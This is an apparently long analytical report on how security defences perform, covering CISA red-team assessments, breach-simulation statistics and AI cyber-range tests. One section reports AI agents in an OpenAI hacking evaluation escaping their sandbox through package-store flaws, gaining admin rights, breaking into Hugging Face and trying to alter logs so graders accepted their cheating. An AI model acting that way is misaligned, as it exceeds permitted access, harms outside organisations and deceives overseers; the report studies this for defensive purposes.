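Thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity, many with higher severity ratings, had buried the real alerts. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the organisation also had several SOCs and endpoint tools with no shared view, and that its analysts had no escalation procedures and little authority to act. They investigated one real alert, about a server that manages software on Windows machines, but closed it as a false positive because they couldn't find out who owned the server.

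At the utility, three employees clicked a malicious link in a phishing email. On each workstation, the endpoint tool raised a medium-severity alert because a program had loaded an unexpected library file. The SOC isolated the machines, and staff reinstalled them before returning them to their users.

Severity ratings therefore can't explain why the results differed. Both SOCs received medium-severity alerts, and only one of them acted.

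CISA then restarted the test at the utility from an "assumed breach". Employees who knew about the assessment ran the team's program on an ordinary machine, which recreated the access the team would have had if the SOC had noticed nothing. From there, the team found the password of a service account in a plain text file. The account had powerful rights over a domain controller, so the team could request the domain's password data from it, as another domain controller would. The data included the secret key used to create Windows sign-in tickets, and anyone with that key can forge a ticket for any user.

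The SOC caught the team again when they tried to use a machine that connects the office network to the water control systems. The team's program failed because the machine couldn't connect to the internet, and the SOC isolated the machine. The team never entered the control systems. In the cloud, the utility's detection rules flagged a mapping tool and an unusual number of data requests, but only after the team had got in. The team could eventually open every employee's mailbox. Paganini mentions no alert about the domain takeover itself.

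### What two organisations can prove

The utility's case shows that a SOC can stop a skilled team at its first foothold using only medium-severity alerts. At the government body, as at Capita, alerts went unanswered. Two organisations are too few to show how common either result is. Even if CISA had picked them at random, one fast response out of two would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of organisations.

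The comparison also can't establish why one SOC did better. CISA credits people and processes. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a note from the water sector's information-sharing body, argues that the utility succeeded because it knew what normal activity looked like and let defenders act fast, not because it had a bigger budget. That explanation fits what happened, but the organisations also differed in their networks, their tools and probably their size. The phishing differed too, because the government body's staff received emails from a trusted internal address. IntelFusions says the two SOCs were under identical pressure, which is too strong because CISA reports thousands of false positives at only one of them.

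The team took over the domain at both organisations, without help at the government body but only after employees had let it back in at the utility. An intruder's chance of taking over a domain is the chance of keeping a foothold multiplied by the chance of getting from there to the domain. At the utility, the first seems to have been low and the second high.

An intruder can partly make up for a low chance of keeping a foothold by trying repeatedly. If the SOC stopped 95% of footholds and each attempt were independent, an intruder would have about a 51% chance of keeping at least one after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14). In practice, each failed attempt would make the defenders more alert. So the utility's fast response protected it well, but fixing the plain text password would have protected it from intruders the SOC missed.

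Both organisations also lacked a Microsoft control that restricts how cloud applications sign in. It would have blocked the team's route to the mailboxes. According to IntelFusions, CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use this control. This is the strongest evidence of a common weakness in the comparison, because it covers every organisation the team has attacked.

### Five months in a federal agency

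CISA (2023) described how the agency's red team moved between the distant sites of one large organisation. CISA has published few of these assessments since then, including two advisories in 2024.

In early 2023, a CISA red team attacked a large federal agency without warning its SOC. The team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. It found a former employee's password file on an open network share, took over the whole Windows domain and moved into a partner organisation. CISA told the SOC about the attack after five months. Until then, the agency didn't appear to be investigating it, even though the team had begun imitating less skilled attackers to get noticed.

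The agency's EDR tools detected and quarantined several of the team's programs, including the one in the first phishing email. But the analysts didn't always read EDR alerts as part of their daily routine, and the tools kept quarantined files for only 30 days. The team used more than seven different remote-control programs, so it could lose one and still have access. One afternoon, a bug made one of these programs send 8 gigabytes of data, and no tool flagged the traffic.

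The agency's Sysmon settings helped the team hide. Sysmon is a Microsoft program that adds detail to the Windows logs, and any user could read the agency's rules for it. The rules excluded everything in certain folders, including one belonging to Google's updater, so the team knew where to put its programs.

System administrators noticed something odd on the agency's Solaris servers, which run a different operating system, and investigated for weeks but never told the SOC. The team watched their search and reinstalled its programs under new names.

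CISA then spent three months working with the agency's staff. It got them to respond quickly to EDR alerts as part of their daily work, and they began to spot new attempts to move between machines. This before-and-after comparison within one organisation is better evidence that reading alerts helps than the contrast between the government body and the utility. But the improvement may not be due to reading alerts alone, because the analysts now knew that a red team was in the network and CISA was also helping them improve their detection rules.

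### A blocked email that nobody followed up

The second advisory from 2024, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a three-month assessment of a critical infrastructure organisation whose endpoint tools did stop the first attack. The team sent phishing emails to 13 people, and one of them ran two malicious programs. The organisation had two endpoint products on its workstations. The team had found out about one in advance, but the other blocked the programs and raised an alert, which nobody read.

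The team got in through a web server instead, using a web shell, a hidden page that runs commands on the server, left behind by someone who had tested the site earlier. Security staff had already warned management about outdated software on the server, and management had accepted the risk. The staff later put a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, in front of the server but left it in monitoring mode. As at Ireland's health service, a tool that could have blocked the intrusion was set only to detect.

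About two weeks later the team controlled a Windows domain controller. EDR caught only a few of the team's programs. The team avoided patterns the tools were known to recognise, and padded its files until they were too large for the EDR tool to upload for analysis. Some old machines had no EDR, and the team stayed on those undetected for several months.

The defenders did much better on the organisation's Linux servers, where they cut the team's access back to four machines. However, they started looking only after CISA reported the vulnerable web server to them. A real intruder would not have given them that warning, so the assessment overstates how well they would have detected a real intruder. It may also understate how well they could have contained one, because they later agreed to just watch so that the test could continue.

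| Organisation | What the tools did | What people did | How the domain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services body, 2026 advisory | Raised low- and medium-severity alerts | Didn't respond | Unnoticed |
| Water utility, 2026 advisory | Raised medium-severity alerts on the first programs | Isolated three machines within 20 minutes | After a restart from assumed breach |
| Critical infrastructure organisation, 2024 advisory | Blocked the phishing, then caught few programs | Left the phishing alert unread, hunted after CISA's warning | After about two weeks |
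| Federal agency, attacked in 2023 | Quarantined several programs | Didn't always read alerts | Unnoticed |

The team took over all four domains, but four cases are too few to show that it would succeed nearly everywhere. If it could take over only half of all organisations, it would still take over all four in a random sample one time in 16. These four were also not a random sample, because they had asked for a test or, in the agency's case, belonged to the government that ran it, and CISA probably publishes its most instructive results. Some broader evidence comes from *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, where CISA writes that its teams commonly gain access to the system that manages Windows accounts and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it well.

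CISA's team is also more careful than many criminals, who reuse well-known tools and generate more activity that defenders can detect. The time it stayed hidden is a better guide to how long espionage groups go undetected than to how long ordinary ransomware attackers do.

### Twelve actions meant to be noticed

Towards the end of the critical infrastructure assessment, the team stopped hiding and tried to provoke a response. CISA lists 12 such actions and the organisation's reaction to each. The actions fall into three groups of four.

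| Reaction | Actions |
|---|---|
| Staff responded | Listing the domain's accounts and computers; sending out 1 gigabyte of mock data; contacting an outside server from a workstation; running simulated ransomware |
| Software reversed the action, with no reported human response | Locking administrators out of their accounts; creating a local administrator on a workstation; doing the same on a server; running a well-known malicious file on a domain controller |
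| No response to the action | Scanning the network from inside; creating a domain administrator; running commands on other machines with an administrator's account; contacting an outside server from a domain controller |

Staff responded to a third of the actions, even though the actions were deliberately noisy and the defenders already knew about the team. They would probably respond to fewer of a careful intruder's actions. But CISA relied partly on what the organisation reported and couldn't see every reaction.

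Some responses were also late or came from outside the SOC. A proxy probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out the gigabyte of data, so the team sent it in 100-megabyte pieces. The defenders cut off the team's access hours later. The simulated ransomware appeared on nine employees' screens. Two reported it, five seem to have restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

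The endpoint tool recognised the malicious file on the domain controller and removed it. This resembles what happened at Interserve, on a smaller scale. CISA comments that finding a malicious file on such an important server should lead to an urgent investigation, because only somebody who already has high-level access could put it there.

### Simulated attacks on production defences

Breach simulation tests many more organisations but only one action at a time. A customer installs the vendor's software, which runs harmless versions of known attack techniques on the customer's real network. The software might list the administrator accounts, for example, or write a file that resembles ransomware. For each action, the customer learns whether a security tool blocked it, whether any log recorded it and whether it raised an alert.

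Picus Security, which sells this kind of testing, publishes a yearly Blue Report that combines the results of its customers' simulations from January to June. The 2025 edition drew on more than 160 million simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. The 2026 edition drew on more than 338 million, and the table's figures for that year come from *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026).

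| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks blocked | 62% | 69% |
| Simulated attacks logged | 54% | 58% |
| Simulated attacks that raised an alert | 14% | 14% |
| Average blocking rate for the ten least-blocked ransomware families | about 44% | 32% |

Tools blocked many of the 86% of simulated attacks that didn't trigger an alert. If the percentages all cover the same simulations, 31% of attacks got past the tools in 2026, and between 17% and 31% were neither blocked nor reported. The lower figure assumes that all the alerts, which covered 14% of attacks, were for attacks that got through, and the higher figure assumes that none were.

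The tools did much worse against intruders who had already signed in, blocking only 37% of their actions. The rate varied widely by technique. The tools blocked about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by starting a service on it, about 10% of attempts to look around the network and collect data, and 1% of attempts to turn off the recording of typed commands.

An intruder can exploit this variation by choosing techniques that the tools rarely block. If an attack takes ten actions and the tools block each one with a probability of 37%, all ten would get through only about 1% of the time (0.63^10). If the probability were 10%, all ten would get through 35% of the time (0.9^10). The average blocking rate depends heavily on which techniques the vendor includes, and is a poor guide to how well the tools would stop an intruder who picks the easiest ones.

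The year-to-year trend is uncertain for a similar reason. The overall blocking rate fell seven percentage points from 69% in 2024, then returned to 69%. Better defences could explain the recovery, but so could new customers or a different mix of simulated attacks. SecurityBrief reports that the blocking rate for techniques for avoiding detection fell from 53% to 47% over the same year.

### Who runs the simulations

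Picus Security sells the tests that reveal these gaps, so it benefits when the gaps look large. Organisations that pay for such tests probably maintain their defences better than most, which would mean that typical organisations are worse defended than these figures suggest. Some customers may instead test the parts of their network that worry them most, which would make the figures look worse than their overall defences.

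Running 338 million simulations doesn't remove this bias. The total also overstates how much independent evidence there is, because repeating a test on the same badly configured tool adds little new information. A customer that ran 1,000 techniques on ten machines every day from January to June would produce 1.81 million simulations, so fewer than 190 such customers could account for the whole total.

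The simulations also differ from real attacks in ways that could make the tools look better or worse than they are. They copy known techniques, which tools detect more easily than the modified programs CISA used. But an EDR tool may raise an alert only after several suspicious actions in a row, so it could reasonably raise no alert when a simulator performs a single action alone.

### Detection rules that don't work

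Detection rules can fail even when the logs contain the evidence. Picus Security found that performance issues accounted for 49% of rule failures in 2026, up from 24% a year earlier. For example, a rule might search so many records that it finishes too late or not at all. Log collection problems accounted for another 41%, down from 50%.

These are shares of the failures, so we can't tell from them what proportion of all rules are broken. Log collection's share could also have fallen just because other failures increased. For example, customers might have had 100 rule failures in 2025, with 50 from log collection and 24 from performance, and 122 in 2026, with 50 from log collection and 60 from performance. Those counts would match the published shares, even though log collection caused as many failures as before.

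CISA's assessments include examples of rules that fail for other reasons. At the critical infrastructure organisation, somebody had disabled the alert for new domain administrators, and the problem was only discovered through the red team's work. Staff switched the alert back on, the red team repeated the action that should have triggered it, and the alert appeared. Repeating the action made this an unusually clean test of one rule on a live network.

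At the federal agency, some rules worked but were too narrow. One looked for a file named "bloodhound.zip", which an intruder can evade by renaming the file. After analysts found a copy of one of the team's programs, they wrote rules to recognise it. These rules caught several similar programs but none from the team's six other remote-control systems.

A simulation could miss this weakness. If it used a file with the expected name, the rule would raise an alert and pass the test, even though anyone who took basic precautions could evade it. Red teams are better at finding such rules because they change their methods to avoid detection. Simulations are better at finding rules that have recently stopped working.

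### From log record to response

Out of every 100 simulated attacks in 2026, 42 left no log record, 44 left a record but raised no alert, and 14 raised an alert, assuming that every attack that raised an alert also left a record. Failures to alert on logged attacks were therefore only slightly more common than failures to log attacks at all.

Not all of the 44 are failures. Administrators list user accounts every day, and a rule that raised an alert each time would add to the kind of noise that hid the real alerts at the government body. A SOC also doesn't need an alert for every action. If an intruder takes 20 actions and each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is about 95%. Real alerts are not fully independent, but the calculation helps explain how all four organisations that CISA attacked received some alerts even though so few actions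 raised one.

The simulations end at the alert, so only CISA's assessments can show whether anybody would have acted on it. At three of the four organisations, analysts received early alerts and left them unread or unanswered. Before Capita's breach, the share of alerts its analysts responded to within an hour stayed below 30%. At that rate, analysts would respond within an hour to at most about four of the 100 simulated attacks, since only 14 raised an alert. A SOC as fast as the utility's might respond to nearly all 14.

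Both kinds of test show that few logged events lead to a response, but simulations cover the step from log to alert at many organisations, while red teams cover the step from alert to response at a few. CISA also found serious failures at earlier steps, such as forged sign-in tickets that raised no alert and old machines that had no EDR tool.

An organisation can raise its alert score in a simulation by adding detection rules, but every new rule also brings false alarms, which can make it harder for analysts to act on the real alerts. If the government body had doubled its alert score this way, its analysts would have had twice as many real alerts to find among even more false ones. CISA instead recommends learning what normal activity looks like and filtering it out, which might leave the score unchanged but make the remaining alerts much easier to act on.

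## Defences that AI-driven intruders met in real networks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Security tools at both companies raised alerts about the agents, and OpenAI staff had investigated one such alert two weeks before the break-in. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), security chiefs from across the industry call this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Both companies published detailed accounts, so there is an unusually full record of how real defences coped with an AI intruder.

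### How the agents reached the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, in order to measure their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) without direct internet access. They fetched software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

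Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. They also left each other notes there, which grew into a message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July. Many were stuck on tasks that no model had solved and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. An internal research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

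### Alerts at OpenAI

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Reports no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Traced the scan and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory had crashed | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
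| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities | Stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, the on-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service.

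On 27 June, the tool was running and detected the activity, and staff read the alert and correctly identified the cause, but then decided to allow it. None of the six failing states describes this failure. OpenAI doesn't explain why they allowed it, but agents in a hacking test are told to attack things, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended. The same scan from an unknown source would probably have alarmed them much more.

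OpenAI responded more forcefully on 5 July, removing the shared password that agents had used and blocking the flaw that had made them administrators. But although on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, incident response leaders didn't know about it or understand its significance. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed.

OpenAI's tools then missed the attack on Hugging Face. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert, and that activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The alert came six days after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

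Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June alert, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But responders had already received an alert 14 days before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if it had led them to a different decision.

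A second change at OpenAI addresses that problem. When the new monitoring pages staff about a severe alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so this rule would have led to a pause.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The figures below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

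| Day | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

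The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but Hugging Face's defenders had less time than that to catch it. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This matches OpenAI's record, in which a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

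The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday. They controlled a whole machine by 19:53 and had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together) at 22:43, though OpenAI puts that last step nearer midnight. If the 22:43 time is right, a security team had less than seven hours after the first command to stop the agents from getting administrator access. Isolating the first server might not have been enough, because the agents had been sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials since about 05:00.

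That is fast, but human intruders can match it. At Capita, the intruder was using a domain administrator's account about four and a half hours after an employee downloaded the malicious file. SANS, a security training institute, estimates from other research that AI gains privileges and moves between machines about 47 times as fast as people. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show an advantage of that size, though Hugging Face's network was too different from Capita's for the comparison to refute the estimate.

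### Early detection or missed alerts

The public accounts seem to disagree about how well Hugging Face's detection worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry, and it says that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, repeats in an opinion column for SC Media that the first signals came from this system.

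SANS emphasises missed alerts instead. It quotes someone at a debrief that Hugging Face held for security leaders, who said, "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level," and then asked how a SOC could miss this.

Someone in the audience probably said those words. One SANS page, which draws on attendees' questions, labels the line "Asked in the debrief" and doesn't name the speaker. Another SANS post attributes it to "the team's debrief", which makes it sound like an admission by Hugging Face. The closing question makes more sense from an outsider, although the speaker may have been repeating what Hugging Face had just told the room.

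Hugging Face's own timeline supports the substance of the remark. As noze summarises it, several layers of security tools, including a SIEM and software that monitors running programs, produced signals. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, and the signals weren't correlated while the attack was running. SANS adds that the alerts arrived at the weekend and that no one on call received a page.

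The two accounts are compatible if the AI-assisted system connected the signals late. The July 16 statement says that the system found the attack but doesn't give an exact time. It says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, since the statement appeared on a Thursday. SANS likewise writes that the agents were active over a weekend before anyone noticed. Hugging Face's listed fixes include paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which it would hardly have needed if paging had worked that Saturday.

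The tools at Hugging Face were present and detecting, but they were "unwatched" for most of the attack. The public accounts are less clear about whether any of them could have blocked what they detected.

### Why the alerts looked minor

According to SANS, the agents worked slowly along several paths and caused no event serious enough to page anyone. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, similarly writes in a post for SANS that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. But SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of an expert panel, says the model was "loud, repetitive, and detectable" because nobody had told it to be stealthy.

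The daily counts suggest that each description fits a different part of the attack. On Friday the agents took one action every 76 seconds on average, which could easily pass for a busy platform's own automated jobs. On Saturday they took one every 11 seconds. Mytton notes that most of the agents' actions achieved nothing, but defenders can detect failed attempts too. Quiet probing may explain why nobody reacted on Friday, but low alert priorities and the fact that nobody was paged better explain the lack of response on Saturday.

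Weak alerts can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one in 10,000 servers is under attack, and a minor alert is three times as likely on an attacked server as on a healthy one. After one such alert, the chance that the server is under attack is still only about 0.03%, so an analyst who judges each alert alone would reasonably dismiss every one. But ten different alerts, each equally informative and independent of the others, multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to about 86%.

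Real alerts are rarely independent. For example, one harmless backup job might set off ten of them. A team can combine alerts safely only if it knows what its own software normally does. The water utility in CISA's test used that knowledge to recognise an intruder from medium-severity alerts.

Decoys could have given a clearer warning. The Hugging Face team said at the debrief that it should have had some, such as fake passwords that no legitimate program would use. Hugging Face grouped the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. If each cluster had a one in 1,000 chance of touching a decoy, the agents would almost certainly have touched at least one. At one in 10,000, the chance would be about 47%. SANS claims that an agent issuing thousands of commands would trip a decoy within the first hour, but this attack didn't test that. A decoy alert would also have had to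 page somebody on a Saturday. False alarms from decoys should be rare, so a company can page someone for every alert.

### Controls that held and settings that didn't

Some of Hugging Face's other defences did block the agents. The company's network stopped direct outgoing traffic, but the agents then sent it through a public relay. One GPT-5.6 agent took over a server's credentials but couldn't use them to read the cluster's stored secrets. Another agent opened a request to change private source code, but the request closed without any change reaching a product.

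The agents mostly went elsewhere when they met these blocks, as in the webcam attack, but other settings gave them far too much access. A provisioning error had given a shared account full administrator rights over several clusters. The agents could also read two keys stored on other systems, one for creating identity tokens and one for the company's private network. After the attack, Hugging Face also closed off a cloud service from which its programs could obtain credentials.

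An endpoint agent in block mode wouldn't necessarily have prevented any of this, because the keys were valid and the accounts had those rights. The six defence states describe security tools, but here the permissions those tools relied on were also wrong.

Neither OpenAI's narrative nor noze's summary mentions the agents switching off security software at Hugging Face. They may have had little reason to, since nobody was acting on the alerts. Greenblatt writes that the agents did try to alter logs at OpenAI so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders, not people. A model that tries to falsify its score might also try to blind a security tool that stands in its way, so these attempts are a reason to let models attack the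 security tools in a range.

The agents also used systems that belonged to others. One was an application that anyone could access without signing in, run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Another was an account whose password had already been exposed online, at a service OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI describes what the agents did with both but mentions no alert at either.

### Investigating with AI tools

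Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the real attack commands in the data because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

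The refusals slowed the investigation, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they delayed detection. An organisation that relies on an outside model to sort its alerts could still face the same problem during an attack. The tool might refuse to read the most important evidence even though it was installed and switched on.

The agents had encoded their traffic, so a scan of the logs for stolen secrets found only a quarter of what investigators recovered after working out the encoding. Hugging Face had kept the necessary records, but an analyst couldn't have understood them just by reading them during the attack. Its reconstruction also drew on the agents' own logs, which investigators recovered from a code sandbox and which were more complete than what victims of human intruders usually have.

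Lee writes that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real malware.

### Other models that left their tests

Other organisations besides Hugging Face also dealt with models that went beyond their tests in 2026. AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers and isolated the machines involved within about an hour. Models under test for Anthropic reached the systems of outside organisations, and the earliest case reportedly went unnoticed for months.

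AISI's team was watching machines it controlled and could isolate. When a model reaches another organisation's network, the tester may see only routine test traffic, while that organisation doesn't know a test is taking place. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in this position until 20 July, when they compared the credentials each had found.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often AI intruders succeed. Testers usually look for them only after something has gone wrong, so a model's failed attempt to enter an outside network may never be investigated. The models also chose targets differently from criminals. Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it held the answers to a test, not because its defences looked weak.

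### Criminals and states that used AI deliberately

People have also used AI to attack real victims, but public reports on these attacks contain less about the defences. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign is mostly about how the attackers used its model, and gives little information about which of the victims' security tools were running, or in what mode. Anthropic noticed the campaign by monitoring the use of its own service, which wouldn't work against attackers who run a model on their own computers.

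Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into a publicly reachable data-analysis program, and an AI agent then apparently carried out the rest of the intrusion, collecting cloud credentials and copying a database in under an hour. A SOC could have met Capita's one-hour target for serious alerts and still lost the data. A SOC as fast as the water utility's would have had a better chance of preventing the theft.

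Amazon's 2026 report on an AI-assisted attacker who targeted firewall users is the most directly relevant to defence states. When a victim turned out to be better defended, the attacker moved on to another, so working defences protected their owners partly by diverting the attacker to someone else.

Such choices can change an attacker's success rate. In the earlier invented example, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts overall. If it quickly recognised and abandoned every well-defended target, its success rate among the attacks it pursued would rise to 70%, which is its rate against failing defences. A range whose only network is well defended can't measure the benefit of moving on to another target.

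### What incident responders saw in 2025

By the end of 2025, incident response firms had found little AI use by intruders. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI in its 2025 caseload, and Mandiant attributed most intrusions that year to basic failures.

The Sophos count is a minimum because an investigator can usually see which commands an intruder ran but not whether a person or a model wrote them. If a criminal ran a chatbot's script by hand, the victim's logs might look the same as if the criminal had written it. Fully autonomous attacks should be easier to recognise. The Cloud Security Alliance lists signs such as many actions running in parallel, repeated actions and invented details in the logs, but a better model may leave fewer of these signs.

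Events in 2026 have made both statements partly out of date. Sophos' figure of one verified case in a year no longer reflects what AI intruders can do, although it may have been a fair description of ordinary crime in 2025. Mandiant's point has held up better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, but they also relied on exposed passwords and an account with too many rights, and no alert woke anyone over the weekend. Joshua Wright, one of the SANS panellists, found no new methods in the attack and judged the agents well short of the best human intruders.

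## Defences installed in cyber ranges used to test AI models

Testers have put AI attackers into networks with no security software, networks with security software that nobody monitored, and networks defended by another AI model. None of the ranges described here had both a commercial EDR tool in block mode and a SOC that responded to its alerts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two ranges. One was The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

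The network had no defensive tools and no defenders, so every machine was in the absent state. AISI also didn't penalise models for actions that would normally raise alerts. A model could try thousands of passwords on one account and score as well as one that signed in quietly with a stolen password. The test therefore didn't measure whether a model could carry out the attack without getting caught.

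The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment and had no defences either. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, since a model with a steady 45% success rate would often produce both scores. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

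AISI expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, has endpoint protection but still no monitoring or incident response. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review the design. The Windows network has three separate account systems, called Active Directory forests, for the corporate, management and research sides. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI didn't deliberately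 leave a way through.

The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. To solve the range, a model had to recover the NT hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows often accepts in place of the password, so anyone who has this one can act as that administrator.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
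|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

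Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that the model has a high success rate on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage 12 in a row only about one time in 20. But AISI ran all 12 attempts against the same network, so a single weakness that the model could reliably find would be enough to produce the score.

### What the endpoint protection could do

Zorz describes Zero Energy's endpoint protection as automated but doesn't name the product or say which mode it ran in. The mode matters more here than in most networks because there was no SOC or AI system to respond to alerts, so a detect-only tool would have had no effect on the attack. If the tool was in block mode, the two Astra models got past a real obstacle 23 times. The word "automated" suggests that the tool blocked at least some activity, but doesn't confirm it.

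Nobody watched the tool in either mode, and it may also have been weaker than the same product in an ordinary company. Zero Energy had no cloud services, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that internet access was off throughout. The lack of internet access made it harder for the models to escape as OpenAI's test agents did in July, but many endpoint tools rely on the vendor's servers to analyse suspicious files and events. Unless AISI gave the tool a separate connection, it had to work without that analysis.

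AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route through a carefully designed network. Hiding from defenders is a different skill, and the Astra models may not have improved much at it. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100% and 85% respectively. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Their evasion scores are too close to easily explain this difference, so success on Zero Energy probably depended much more on finding and exploiting software flaws than on stealth.

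### Settings that made Zero Energy easier

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. Three features of the network also helped the attacker.

AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps sign-in secrets in a protected part of memory, where even an intruder with administrator rights can't easily copy them. It didn't work well because the range ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard doesn't protect the password database on a domain controller, so it might not have prevented the theft of the final hash, but it could have made other passwords harder to steal on the way. Turning it off weakened the range's defences, though for a technical reason that most real organisations don't have.

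The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10–13 November, so the network was at least two months behind. The models could still try to exploit any flaw Microsoft had fixed in that time.

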